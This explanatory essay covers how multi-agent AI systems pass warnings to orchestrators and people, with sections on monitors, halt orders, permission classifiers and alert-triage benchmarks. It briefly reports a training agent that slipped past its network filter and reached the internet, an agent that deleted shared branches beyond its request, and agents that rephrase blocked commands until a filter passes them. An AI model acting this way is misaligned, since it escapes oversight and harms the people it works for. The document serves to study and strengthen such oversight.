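A subagent that only reports when it has finished may report too late. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes POrchestra, a system in which subagents can pause at any logical point and ask the orchestrator for changes. A message has three parts: the subagent's status, the change it wants, and evidence such as the output of a tool. The orchestrator can change the subagent's goal, information, tools or budget, or end its work. If the work continues, the subagent keeps its full history, with the change added as a new entry.

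Feng and colleagues also calculate the delay this avoids. Suppose a subagent must run for at least 40 steps, the orchestrator can intervene only after it finishes, and a problem is equally likely to arise at any step. The chance that the orchestrator can respond within four steps of the problem is at most 4/40, or 10%. For an 80-step assignment, it is 5%. Splitting the work into shorter assignments would raise this chance, but each new subagent would start without the previous one's history.

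In tests on research, digital assistance and software engineering, POrchestra's success rate was on average 9.1% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest alternative. This measures completed tasks, not whether warnings arrived in time. The subagents also had a reason to ask for help, because they had hit obstacles in their own work, but subagent 5 can finish its check without telling anyone that another agent's plan has become dangerous. Pausing subagent 5 wouldn't stop subagent 2, so the orchestrator would still have to act.

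*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* covers a sender that interrupts its own work, while *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) covers a listener that interrupts the sender. In the second paper's experiments, one agent sent a message in chunks of 16 tokens, and the listener decided after each chunk whether to interrupt.

Models guided only by a prompt interrupted too early. In a meeting-scheduling task, the listener interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had almost four chunks. It then had to ask for what it had missed, which raised the average number of messages from 11.5 to 15. In a word-guessing game, interruptions lowered a small model's success rate from 74% to 50%. When asked how well it understood the message, a GPT-4o listener usually reported good or full understanding even when its guess was wrong.

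The researchers then trained listeners with HANDRAISER. They simulated how conversations would continue after interruptions at different points, and labeled an interruption as good if it reduced the amount of text without making the result worse. The trained listeners communicated 32.2% less than listeners that couldn't interrupt, and did about as well or better on the tasks. When all three agents in the scheduling task could interrupt each other, each round became shorter, but the number of rounds rose from about 13 to 20.

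These were older models, and newer ones may judge their own understanding better. Still, an orchestrator should read a whole warning before acting on it. Subagent 5 might begin its message by reporting 40,000 missing records and only then explain that it has already paused the deletion. Warnings are short, so cutting one off would save little time.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can check an action before or after it happens. The 1,000-agent run did both. According to Martin, the team wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, with each agent working in an isolated environment without internet access. A classifier examined every command and file change before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions offline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise treats isolation, blocking safeguards and monitoring as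 separate protections.

Only a check that runs before an action can prevent an irreversible mistake, but it delays every action it examines. If an agent runs 500 commands in a job, a one-second check of each adds about eight minutes, while a careful 30-second review of each adds more than four hours. So for most actions, the slower review has to happen afterward, or only when the fast check finds something suspicious.

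A later review can also consider more of an agent's actions together. An agent might copy the password table to a temporary folder, compress the folder an hour later, and upload it under an ordinary name. A reviewer with the whole record could recognize the theft even if a classifier that reads one command at a time had approved all three steps, though perhaps too late to prevent it.

False alarms are more disruptive when a check blocks actions. If each of 1,000 agents issued 500 harmless commands and a classifier wrongly blocked 1% of them, each agent would lose five commands and the team would lose 5,000. An orchestrator that spent two minutes on each would need about 167 hours. It makes more sense to tell the agent why its command was blocked, let it try another approach, and escalate only serious or repeated blocks. The software should count the attempts, because an agent that keeps rephrasing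 a forbidden command may eventually find a version that passes.

The Fermat run shows that a very large team can finish a long job with a check on every command. However, a bad edit to a proof is easy to undo. A company that moves customer data has more to lose if the classifier misses a harmful command.

### Halt orders

When blocking fails, somebody may have to stop an agent that is already running. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

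Detection and acknowledgment together had taken 15 minutes. Nearly all the delay came between the acknowledgment and the stop, so a more sensitive monitor would have made little difference.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job that runs a model on the company's research infrastructure. The system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop model output if it goes down itself. Stopping output is the safer response to an outage, but it could interrupt a lot of harmless work.

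The 35 seconds start at the decision, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that window. That may be fast enough for a long training run in an isolated environment, but it would be far too slow for the migration.

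Damage can occur even if the decision is immediate. In 35 seconds, a program that polls 30 times a second can send another 1,050 requests. In the migration, somebody would have to give the halt order by 14:03:25. Halting a model's output may not stop a command it has already issued. If subagent 2 has sent the deletion command, the database server may carry it out after the subagent stops, so the halt order should also withdraw the agent's access and cancel its running commands.

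A halt order shouldn't depend on the orchestrator, which may be busy, mistaken or itself the problem. In DACS, messages from the user wait until the current focus session ends, so a "stop" message would wait too. A halt order needs its own path, much as a non-maskable interrupt normally has its own line to the processor. Developers should test that path regularly on a running job, because the automatic stop in September failed the first time it was needed.

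### Saving and resuming interrupted work

A processor saves its place before it handles an interrupt. An agent needs to save more, because other agents may change things while it is away. If a warning stops subagent 3 halfway through the switch to the new server, its saved record might look like this:

| What to save | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal and progress | Seven of twelve applications switched |
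| Commands still running | A restart of the eighth application, begun at 13:59 |
| Locks held | The application settings file |
| Steps that must not run twice | An email to customers about the outage, already sent |
| Assumptions | The new server contains all customer records |

Software should write most of this record from its own logs, since a model in the middle of a task may record its own actions incorrectly. The record belongs outside the context window, where compaction can't remove it. Before an agent holding a lock pauses, either the agent should release the lock or the software should note who holds it and for how long. Otherwise an interrupted agent could block the others, as the weather task did on Mars Pathfinder.

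A separate agent with a fresh context can handle a long warning and return a two-line result, which keeps the investigation out of the orchestrator's context window. But it will need the relevant part of the plan, or it may misjudge the warning for the same reason subagent 5 did.

Before an agent resumes, software should check whether its running commands finished and whether another agent has changed its files. Then the orchestrator should review the agent's assumptions. The backup warning has shown that the new server may lack 40,000 customer records, so subagent 3 shouldn't switch the eighth application until the orchestrator has decided whether to restore the missing records or move the seven applications back.

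## Passing warnings on to people

Some warnings should reach a person before the orchestrator acts on them. The orchestrator could decide by itself whether to move the seven applications back to the old server, but a bad decision would hurt the company's staff and customers.

### Which warnings need a person

A person should have the final say when an action is irreversible and the agents can't settle the facts. Software can pause the deletion of the old database while a subagent recounts the records in the backup. If every record is there, a fixed rule can let the deletion proceed. If two counts disagree, someone responsible for customer data should decide.

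Agents should also refer conflicts of authority to a person. Suppose the spending monitor must stop the job when the budget runs out, but the orchestrator has instructions to finish tonight. Neither has authority over the other, and letting the orchestrator raise its own budget would make the limit pointless. A similar problem arises when an agent interprets its instructions broadly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

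Warnings about the orchestrator need to reach people without passing through it. OpenAI has such a route for its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK. A separate monitor reviews the agents' work, and the company's safety and security teams examine the cases it flags. In five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but the number of cases that both the monitor and employees missed is unknown.

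In the migration, the command monitor should be able to page an engineer directly if the orchestrator orders the deletion while the backup warning is still open.

### Approving permission prompts

Asking a person before every risky step can cause approval fatigue. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and that the company noticed the fatigue within weeks.

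The approval rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped paying attention. If 93% of the commands were harmless, a careful reviewer would also approve 93%. The number of dangerous commands people approve is a more useful measure.

Anthropic later tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work, and in each session replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

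The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work and may have been less careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, missing 86% of clearly dangerous commands is a very poor result for a safety check.

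By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. People often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, but they do seem to read plans. This suggests asking people about a few larger decisions instead of many individual commands.

Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often. Supervising agents this way depends on the user noticing when one goes off track, and Anthropic considers it much less likely to work with multi-agent systems.

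### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first added a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that an agent's commands can reach. Most commands inside the sandbox need no approval, and the number of approval prompts fell by 84%.

The company then built auto mode, in which a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

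Anthropic tested the two-stage classifier on its own employees' work. It blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, largely because the classifier didn't check some file edits.

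The classifier did far better than the testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

In multi-agent work, the classifier also checks each task the orchestrator delegates. Without this check, instructions the orchestrator made up for a subagent would look as if they came from the user. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and attaches a warning to its results if something looks wrong.

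When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Deleting a customer database is one such change, but the review will be more useful if the engineer hasn't already approved 50 harmless commands that night. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a system the self-driving company Nuro once built, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack.

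### Security analysts and their alarms

A security operations center, a team that watches an organization's computers for attacks, is the closest working example of people at the end of an escalation pipeline. Its analysts receive large numbers of automatic alarms and must decide which to act on.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers and interviewed 21 from seven centers. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 18 said that automated systems could not do the first analysis without a person.

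The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Survey answers varied widely. One person reported that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200. The interviews suggest that most of the "false positives" were benign triggers, meaning alarms that correctly detect a pattern with a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

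Analysts could dismiss such alarms only if they knew the organization well. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Neither that team nor the networking team sitting next to it had known about the tool. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies also passed on too many alarms, partly because they feared looking incompetent or being fined.

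Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants mainly through their own contacts, mostly in the British security industry, so their study is better evidence of why alarms are hard to judge than of how often they are wrong.

In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target detected the program that criminals were using to steal customers' card details. Staff in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target had also switched off a function that could have deleted the program automatically.

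### Agents that triage alerts first

Several research teams have had language-model agents investigate alerts before an analyst sees them. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) divided the work among agents that choose a line of investigation, collect evidence and write a report. If any line of investigation gives cause for concern, the alert goes to a person. The team tested the system using a collection of several thousand investigations from real security operations centers.

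CORTEX had a reported false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. It took a median of 152 seconds per alert, over three times as long as the single agent. However, Wei and colleagues say they calculated the false-positive rate on alerts that the system had labeled as needing no action. If that description is accurate, 14.2% is the share of dismissed alerts that did need action, which is a more worrying error than a false alarm. They don't report the share of real threats that CORTEX closed.

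In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured the share of attack-related alerts that agents close instead of escalating. They gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them related to the attack. The agents had to search the records for evidence and then close or escalate each alert. Five common agent designs closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack-related alerts.

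Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One design, which chose each search based on the previous result, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Having agents check their own conclusions made the results worse. In one design, the check corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong.

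Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent investigates and commits to a conclusion, a second challenges it using only the evidence, and a third decides. AIDA can close an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. It closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Nearly all of those sent to analysts were real attacks, and about 12 were false alarms.

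This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated only those two types would have caught 220, two more than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known in advance that this rule would work, and it might fail on another network. AIDA did worse on the rare types, missing all three alerts about scans for vulnerable services and one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights.

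In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigating agent caught 50 without the other two agents, the same number as the full system. The better recall therefore probably came from how that agent gathered evidence. Challenging the conclusion reduced false alarms from five to one.

The main tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), the newer GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but on a second set it recognized only four of five real attacks. The agents in Tsegai and colleagues' study also had to find the evidence themselves.

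In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested language models in a simulation of a large technology company. Models that could close alerts without restriction removed about 90% of the false alarms they reviewed, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when its confidence was high.

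The detectors found 127 of 209 simulated attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's output, so only the other 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 missed none of those 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it missed four attacks when Canale repeated the test on three new simulations. Limiting what the model could close therefore helped a great deal, but the 82 attacks that no detector found were a bigger problem than the model's mistakes.

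An analyst who receives a false alarm will usually discover the error, but a real alert that an agent closes may go unnoticed. People therefore need to review a sample of closed alerts, including some where the agent's searches found nothing.

### The dispute over agents as first responders

Software companies keep engineers on call to deal with faults at any hour. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond first instead. Tane says companies set alert thresholds high to limit how often they wake engineers. Agents could investigate far weaker signals, close false alarms, prepare repairs, and page a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already gathered. Tane is building a product that does this.

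Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein (2026) expects agents to fix many problems, but warns of complicated incidents in which their attempted repairs cause more damage. People would then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. Hochstein points to the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX crashes as cases where complex automation behaved in ways people didn't expect.

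Tane's proposal depends on agents recognizing when they can't solve a problem, but many models overestimate their chances of success. A company could also adopt only part of the proposal, letting agents investigate problems but not make repairs.

Anthropic has done roughly that with the system that tests and releases its code. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, fixed rules raise the alerts, and an agent investigates and helps decide whether to page an engineer. The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, which would be too slow for the database migration. The fixes it proposes are usually code changes that an engineer reviews. This is the company's account of its own product, and it doesn't include how often the agent failed to page someone when it should have.

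Canale's simulation provides some evidence for both sides. When software acted automatically on the model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and people had to review only six cases a day, but two of its 16 daily actions were against harmless activity. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes but had 76 reviews a day. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the automatic system may have been faster partly because it handled easier ones.

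Tane suggests a trial in which an agent investigates a team's noisiest alert for two weeks and posts its findings before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often the engineers reached a conclusion the agent hadn't. The trial takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't settle the dispute. The noisiest alert may not signal any serious problem in two weeks, and engineers who read the agent's conclusion first may be inclined to agree with it.

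A better test would randomly assign incidents to one of three arrangements: people respond first, agents respond first and can make repairs, or agents investigate while the system pages a person. The researchers would need to measure:

- the total harm from each incident, including harm from attempted repairs
- how long it took before a person knew about the incident
- how long that person needed to understand it after a failed repair
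- how many real problems the agents closed, based on people's review of a sample.

Serious, unfamiliar incidents are rare, so researchers would have to combine results from many companies or plant faults. Tane would have a strong case if agents did less harm overall, even counting the incidents they made worse. Hochstein would be right if agents saved a few minutes on ordinary faults but turned some serious ones into disasters.

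Until somebody runs such a test, it is sensible to let agents investigate first and make only repairs that are easy to undo. The system should page a person after the first failed repair, or immediately if there is a risk of permanent harm.

### A procedure for handing over a warning

1. Hold any dangerous action first, if the hold itself is safe. This can turn a four-minute emergency into a decision that can wait an hour.

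2. Choose a first and a second contact who both have the authority to decide. The paging software should reach them without going through the orchestrator.

3. Send a message that the person can act on without having followed the job. It should begin with the decision needed, then give the fields of the original warning, what the agents have tried, whether they are still making changes, and what will happen if nobody answers. It should also explain why the system raised the warning, since analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they didn't trust alarms that gave no reason. Papapanagiotou (2025) recommends adding the service and its owner, the latest release, recent changes to settings, and the parts that are failing most. Software should assemble all this in under 30 seconds.

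4. Start a timer, and stop it only when somebody accepts responsibility. An acknowledgment from an agent is not enough, because it usually means only "I saw this", as tianpan.co's *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026) points out. To set the timer, subtract the time needed for the response from the time left, then divide the rest among the contacts. If the deadline is an hour away and the response takes 20 minutes, two contacts get 20 minutes each.

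5. Decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. An irreversible action should stay on hold. Ending the whole process, as Claude Code does, is often safe, but it could leave a job half done. Sometimes waiting is the greater danger, for example when an agent needs approval to block an attack in progress. For those cases, people should authorize a limited response beforehand.

6. Give the person control. Once somebody has accepted responsibility, agents should stop changing the affected resource unless that person tells them to continue. Papapanagiotou recommends that any change an agent proposes should come with a preview and a reason, and wait for a person's confirmation.

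### The database migration at night

Suppose subagent 5 finds the missing records at 02:00, and subagent 2 will delete the old database at 02:04. The engineer on call is asleep and would probably need more than four minutes to wake up, log in and read the message, so software has to save the records.

Once the deletion is on hold, the records are safe. The system still pages the engineer because seven applications are already using the new server, and some of the customers whose records are missing may be unable to log in. If no application had moved yet, the rest could wait until morning.

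| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | Software holds the deletion, tells subagent 3 to stop at the next safe point, and pages the first engineer |
| 02:01 | The orchestrator assigns a recount |
| 02:06 | The recount confirms the gap, and software adds the result to the page |
| 02:10 | Nobody has accepted responsibility, so software calls the second engineer |
| 02:13 | The second engineer opens the message, but the timer keeps running |
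| 02:16 | The second engineer accepts responsibility, and the timer stops |

The message might begin: "Seven live applications are missing 40,000 customer records. Should we restore the records to the new server or move the applications back? The old database is safe and will stay on hold until you release it."

If neither engineer answers, the deletion stays on hold, subagent 3 stays paused, and the software keeps calling. The orchestrator shouldn't move the seven applications back by itself, because customers may have placed orders on the new server since the switch, and those orders would be missing from the old one. Subagent 6 should stop converting addresses, because more conversions would complicate a restoration. Subagent 8 can carry on with the documentation.

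The budget will run out at 02:30. The second engineer can approve more money while dealing with the records, which avoids another call. If nobody approves more, the spending monitor will stop the agents, so the hold must stay in place without them.

The software needs to send a separate page about the password warning only if it finds that subagent 4 is sending passwords somewhere other than the new server. It should then block the transfer and call the security team directly. The warnings about the postal codes, the slow search and the outdated library can go in the morning report.

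## Testing an escalation pipeline

The migration's nighttime plan relies on a hold, a recount and a paging system that nobody has tried together. Developers can test them by planting a fault and following the warning through the pipeline.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Recall by severity | The share of critical faults that produced a warning, then the same for lesser faults |
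| Precision | The share of warnings at each priority level that were right |
| Time to delivery | From the first evidence of the fault until the receiver has the warning in its context |
| Time to action | From the first evidence until the response takes effect |
| Critical faults stopped in time | The share of all critical faults that led to action before the point of no return |
| Load | The minutes of handling each receiver gets per hour, on average and at the busiest time |

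A test should measure delay from when the evidence first exists. If the backup finished at 13:30 with 40,000 records missing and subagent 5 didn't count them until 13:59, those 29 minutes are part of the delay, even though no warning existed yet.

Lost warnings also make the pipeline look faster than it is, because they have no delivery time and so drop out of the average. To avoid a similar distortion, the fifth measure counts all critical faults, including those nobody reported.

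A test report should list results for rare, critical faults separately, because an average dominated by common faults can hide them. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches by game players looking for forbidden objects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one target in a hundred were ultra-rare and the rest common, the overall detection rate would still be about 91%.

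### How orchestrators handle late results

The benchmark *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest existing test of the orchestrator's part in an escalation pipeline. It has 200 tasks, such as repairing software and archiving invoices, adapted from five older benchmarks. An orchestrator delegates parts of each task and keeps working while its subagents run. It then receives a result that may or may not change what it should do.

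In ordinary use, results arrive at unpredictable moments, which makes runs hard to compare. Async-RBench therefore has a controller that holds each result until certain conditions are met, for example until the orchestrator has produced the work that the result will call into question. If the conditions aren't met within a set time, the controller releases the result anyway. It adds at most one new result to each call to the model, and then normally lets the orchestrator respond up to four times before delivering the next.

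The tasks cover eight scenarios, with 25 tasks each. The scores, out of 100, are averages across nine models:

| Scenario | What arrives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed authority | Authoritative facts, after work based on provisional ones | 29.1 |
| Staleness and ordering | An old report, after a newer state has taken effect | 40.2 |
| Conflicting results | Evidence for a different conclusion | 31.2 |
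| Duplication and replay | A second copy of an earlier report | 8.6 |
| Partial to complete | The full result, after a fragment of it | 21.3 |
| Subagent failure | News that a subagent has failed or refused its part | 12.2 |
| Scope and dependencies | A result that affects more of the task than planned | 57.5 |
| Resource stragglers | A crucial result that is late while computing capacity shrinks | 60.7 |

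For each task, the researchers wrote an "event response contract" that the agents can't see. It lists what the orchestrator must change, preserve, avoid and verify, and what must be true at the end. It doesn't prescribe a sequence of actions. A contract for the backup warning might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Change | Hold the deletion of the old database |
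| Preserve | Keep the user accounts that subagent 4 has already moved |
| Avoid | Don't restart the migration or email customers a second time |
| Verify | Recount the records |
| Outcome | Every customer record still exists when the job ends |

Each part gets a score from 0 to 1. The process score *P* is the average of the first four parts, leaving out any that don't apply, and *Q* is the score for the outcome. The Dynamic Replanning Score for the event is then

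DRS = 100 × (*P* + *Q*) / 2

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra incorporated late requirements into a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never checked the revision. It completed two of these three steps and the task had no forbidden actions, so *P* was 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so *Q* was 1 and the score was 83.3.

This formula gives too much partial credit for critical warnings. Suppose the orchestrator recounts the records, keeps the accounts and avoids both forbidden actions, but never holds the deletion. *P* is 3/4 and *Q* is 0, so the orchestrator scores 37.5 despite losing 40,000 customer records, above the benchmark's overall average of 32.6. A developer who reuses the contract should treat the outcome of a critical warning as pass or fail, and use the other parts to find out what went wrong.

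### Scores from 19 to 45

Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.7 Plus, Gemini 3 Flash High, Qwen3.5 27B, GLM5.3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In each run, the same model served as orchestrator and subagents. Overall scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini to 45.1 for Claude. They did not test stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra, so these scores don't show the best that agents can now do.

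The tasks can be done. For each of three of the models, the researchers compared three continuations from the same saved state. A recovery program written for the event scored 96 to 99, and the model responding freely scored 19 to 40. A continuation the model had generated without seeing the result scored 4 to 16, which is above zero because an agent that ignores a message can still leave good work alone.

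Average scores obscure large differences between scenarios here too. Qwen3.7 Plus had the highest score of any model for late results under shrinking capacity (85.9) but scored only 6.9 when a subagent failed.

The low scores for duplicates and failed subagents suggest that orchestrators have trouble leaving sound work alone, but they don't establish it, because an event scores zero if the orchestrator ends the run before the result arrives, and the scenarios use different tasks. When the result is a warning, ending the run before it arrives is itself a serious failure. In one run, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held a set of plans the task required, and the shutdown canceled that subagent. Software can prevent this by keeping a job from ending while subagents are running or warnings are open.

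All nine models completed fewer tasks when results arrived one at a time (asynchronous delivery) than when software waited for every subagent and delivered the results together (batched delivery). The average completion rate was 26.0% with asynchronous delivery and 29.7% with batched delivery. Eight of the nine models also used more tokens with asynchronous delivery. This is a fair argument for batching routine results, but not for batching urgent warnings.

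Zeng and colleagues also tried telling three models to rebuild their remaining plan after every result. Scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, while the number of model calls rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. The researchers don't report whether the models rebuilt their plans, so the instruction may have helped so little because the models ignored it or because their new plans were little better.

Each task has only one event that counts, so the benchmark doesn't test a moment like 14:00 in the migration, when six warnings need attention at once. Most of its messages are ordinary results, and the orchestrator has to infer that something is wrong. An explicit warning with a deadline should be easier to handle, but that needs a separate test.

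### Interruptions from users

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes InterruptBench, which tests a different kind of interruption. While an agent works on one of 165 web tasks, such as finding a route or managing an online shop, the user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a condition, usually about 60% of the way through.

Agents completed more tasks when they received more interruptions, because each message contained information they needed for the right answer. An agent that received fewer messages was working from a wrong or incomplete request. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 5% of tasks with no interruptions and 42% with three, while Mistral Large 3 went from 3% to 14%. Five of the six models improved with every message, but DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three than with two.

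In InterruptBench's tests, a user's message always requires a change of plan, and the agent has no reason to doubt it. An orchestrator must also handle messages that are false, outdated or repeated. A good score on InterruptBench is therefore weak evidence that an agent can keep to its plan when it should.

Zou and colleagues describe a failure that could also occur in an escalation pipeline. A user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times, then added that the trip would start at Randyland. In the failed run, the starting point on the map page did not change, so the agent answered for the wrong route. Similarly, an orchestrator could acknowledge the backup warning but leave the deletion on the schedule. A tester should check the schedule and the database, and ignore the orchestrator's account of its actions.

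### Detecting a failure and warning of it in time

A monitor can have excellent recall and still be useless for prevention. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, November 2026) studies a failure with a clear starting point, in which a language model begins to repeat itself and continues until it reaches its length limit.

Researchers collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three small open models. Another model marked the token at which each loop began, and people checked these marks in the test data. The monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it generates each token. The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm, then checked whether the first alarm came before or after the loop began.

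For comparison, they included a rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the length limit.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops detected by the length rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Length rule's alarms that came before the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Loops detected by the probe | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Probe's first alarms that came before the loop | 66% | 59% | 26% |
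| Random alarms that would come before the loop | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Probe's median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks failures above healthy cases, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The length rule scored above 0.998 for all three models, but it raises the alarm only after the loop has used up the whole response.

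The probes gave advance warning on two of the models. On prompts from two new sources, false alarms stayed below 1%, but only 20% of the Llama probe's first alarms and 12% of the Mistral probe's came before the loop. A developer who checked only the false-alarm rate in a new setting wouldn't notice that the warnings had become late.

De Negri and colleagues point to a similar problem in hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.87 across all its predictions. The AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had ordered any related test or treatment. The model may have been relying partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. A monitor that reads subagent 5's transcript could likewise appear to detect the incomplete backup when it is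 only repeating what subagent 5 has just written.

Even a warning that comes before the failure can be too late. At 50 tokens a second, 172 tokens take about three and a half seconds, which is long enough for software to stop the model but not for an orchestrator to read a message. In the first timeline for the migration, the steps between finding the gap and deciding what to do took 3 minutes and 10 seconds. An alarm from a monitor at 14:02 would have come two minutes before the deletion, too late to prevent it. Testers should compare each warning's lead time with the time the rest of the pipeline needs.

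### Why testers have to plant rare faults

If a company has a critical fault every three months, it will take 15 years to collect 60 of them. Planting faults is therefore the only practical way to measure how a pipeline handles critical ones.

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether the image was planted, and it records every hit and miss.

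Planted threats may also help people find real ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that volunteers in a study by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of cases, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners got better at detecting threats when threats became frequent, and stayed better after they became rare again.

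The kinds of problems testers plant matter as much as how often they plant them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers mixed in 50 extra trials with a planted target and told the students afterward where it was. Students got better at finding a letter that was always planted, but not one that was never planted. A company that plants only missing records may therefore keep its engineers alert only to missing records.

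The benefit of planted cases isn't certain even for people. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they did no better than having two people check each image. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found far fewer misses when people could correct their last answer, which suggests many misses were hasty responses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

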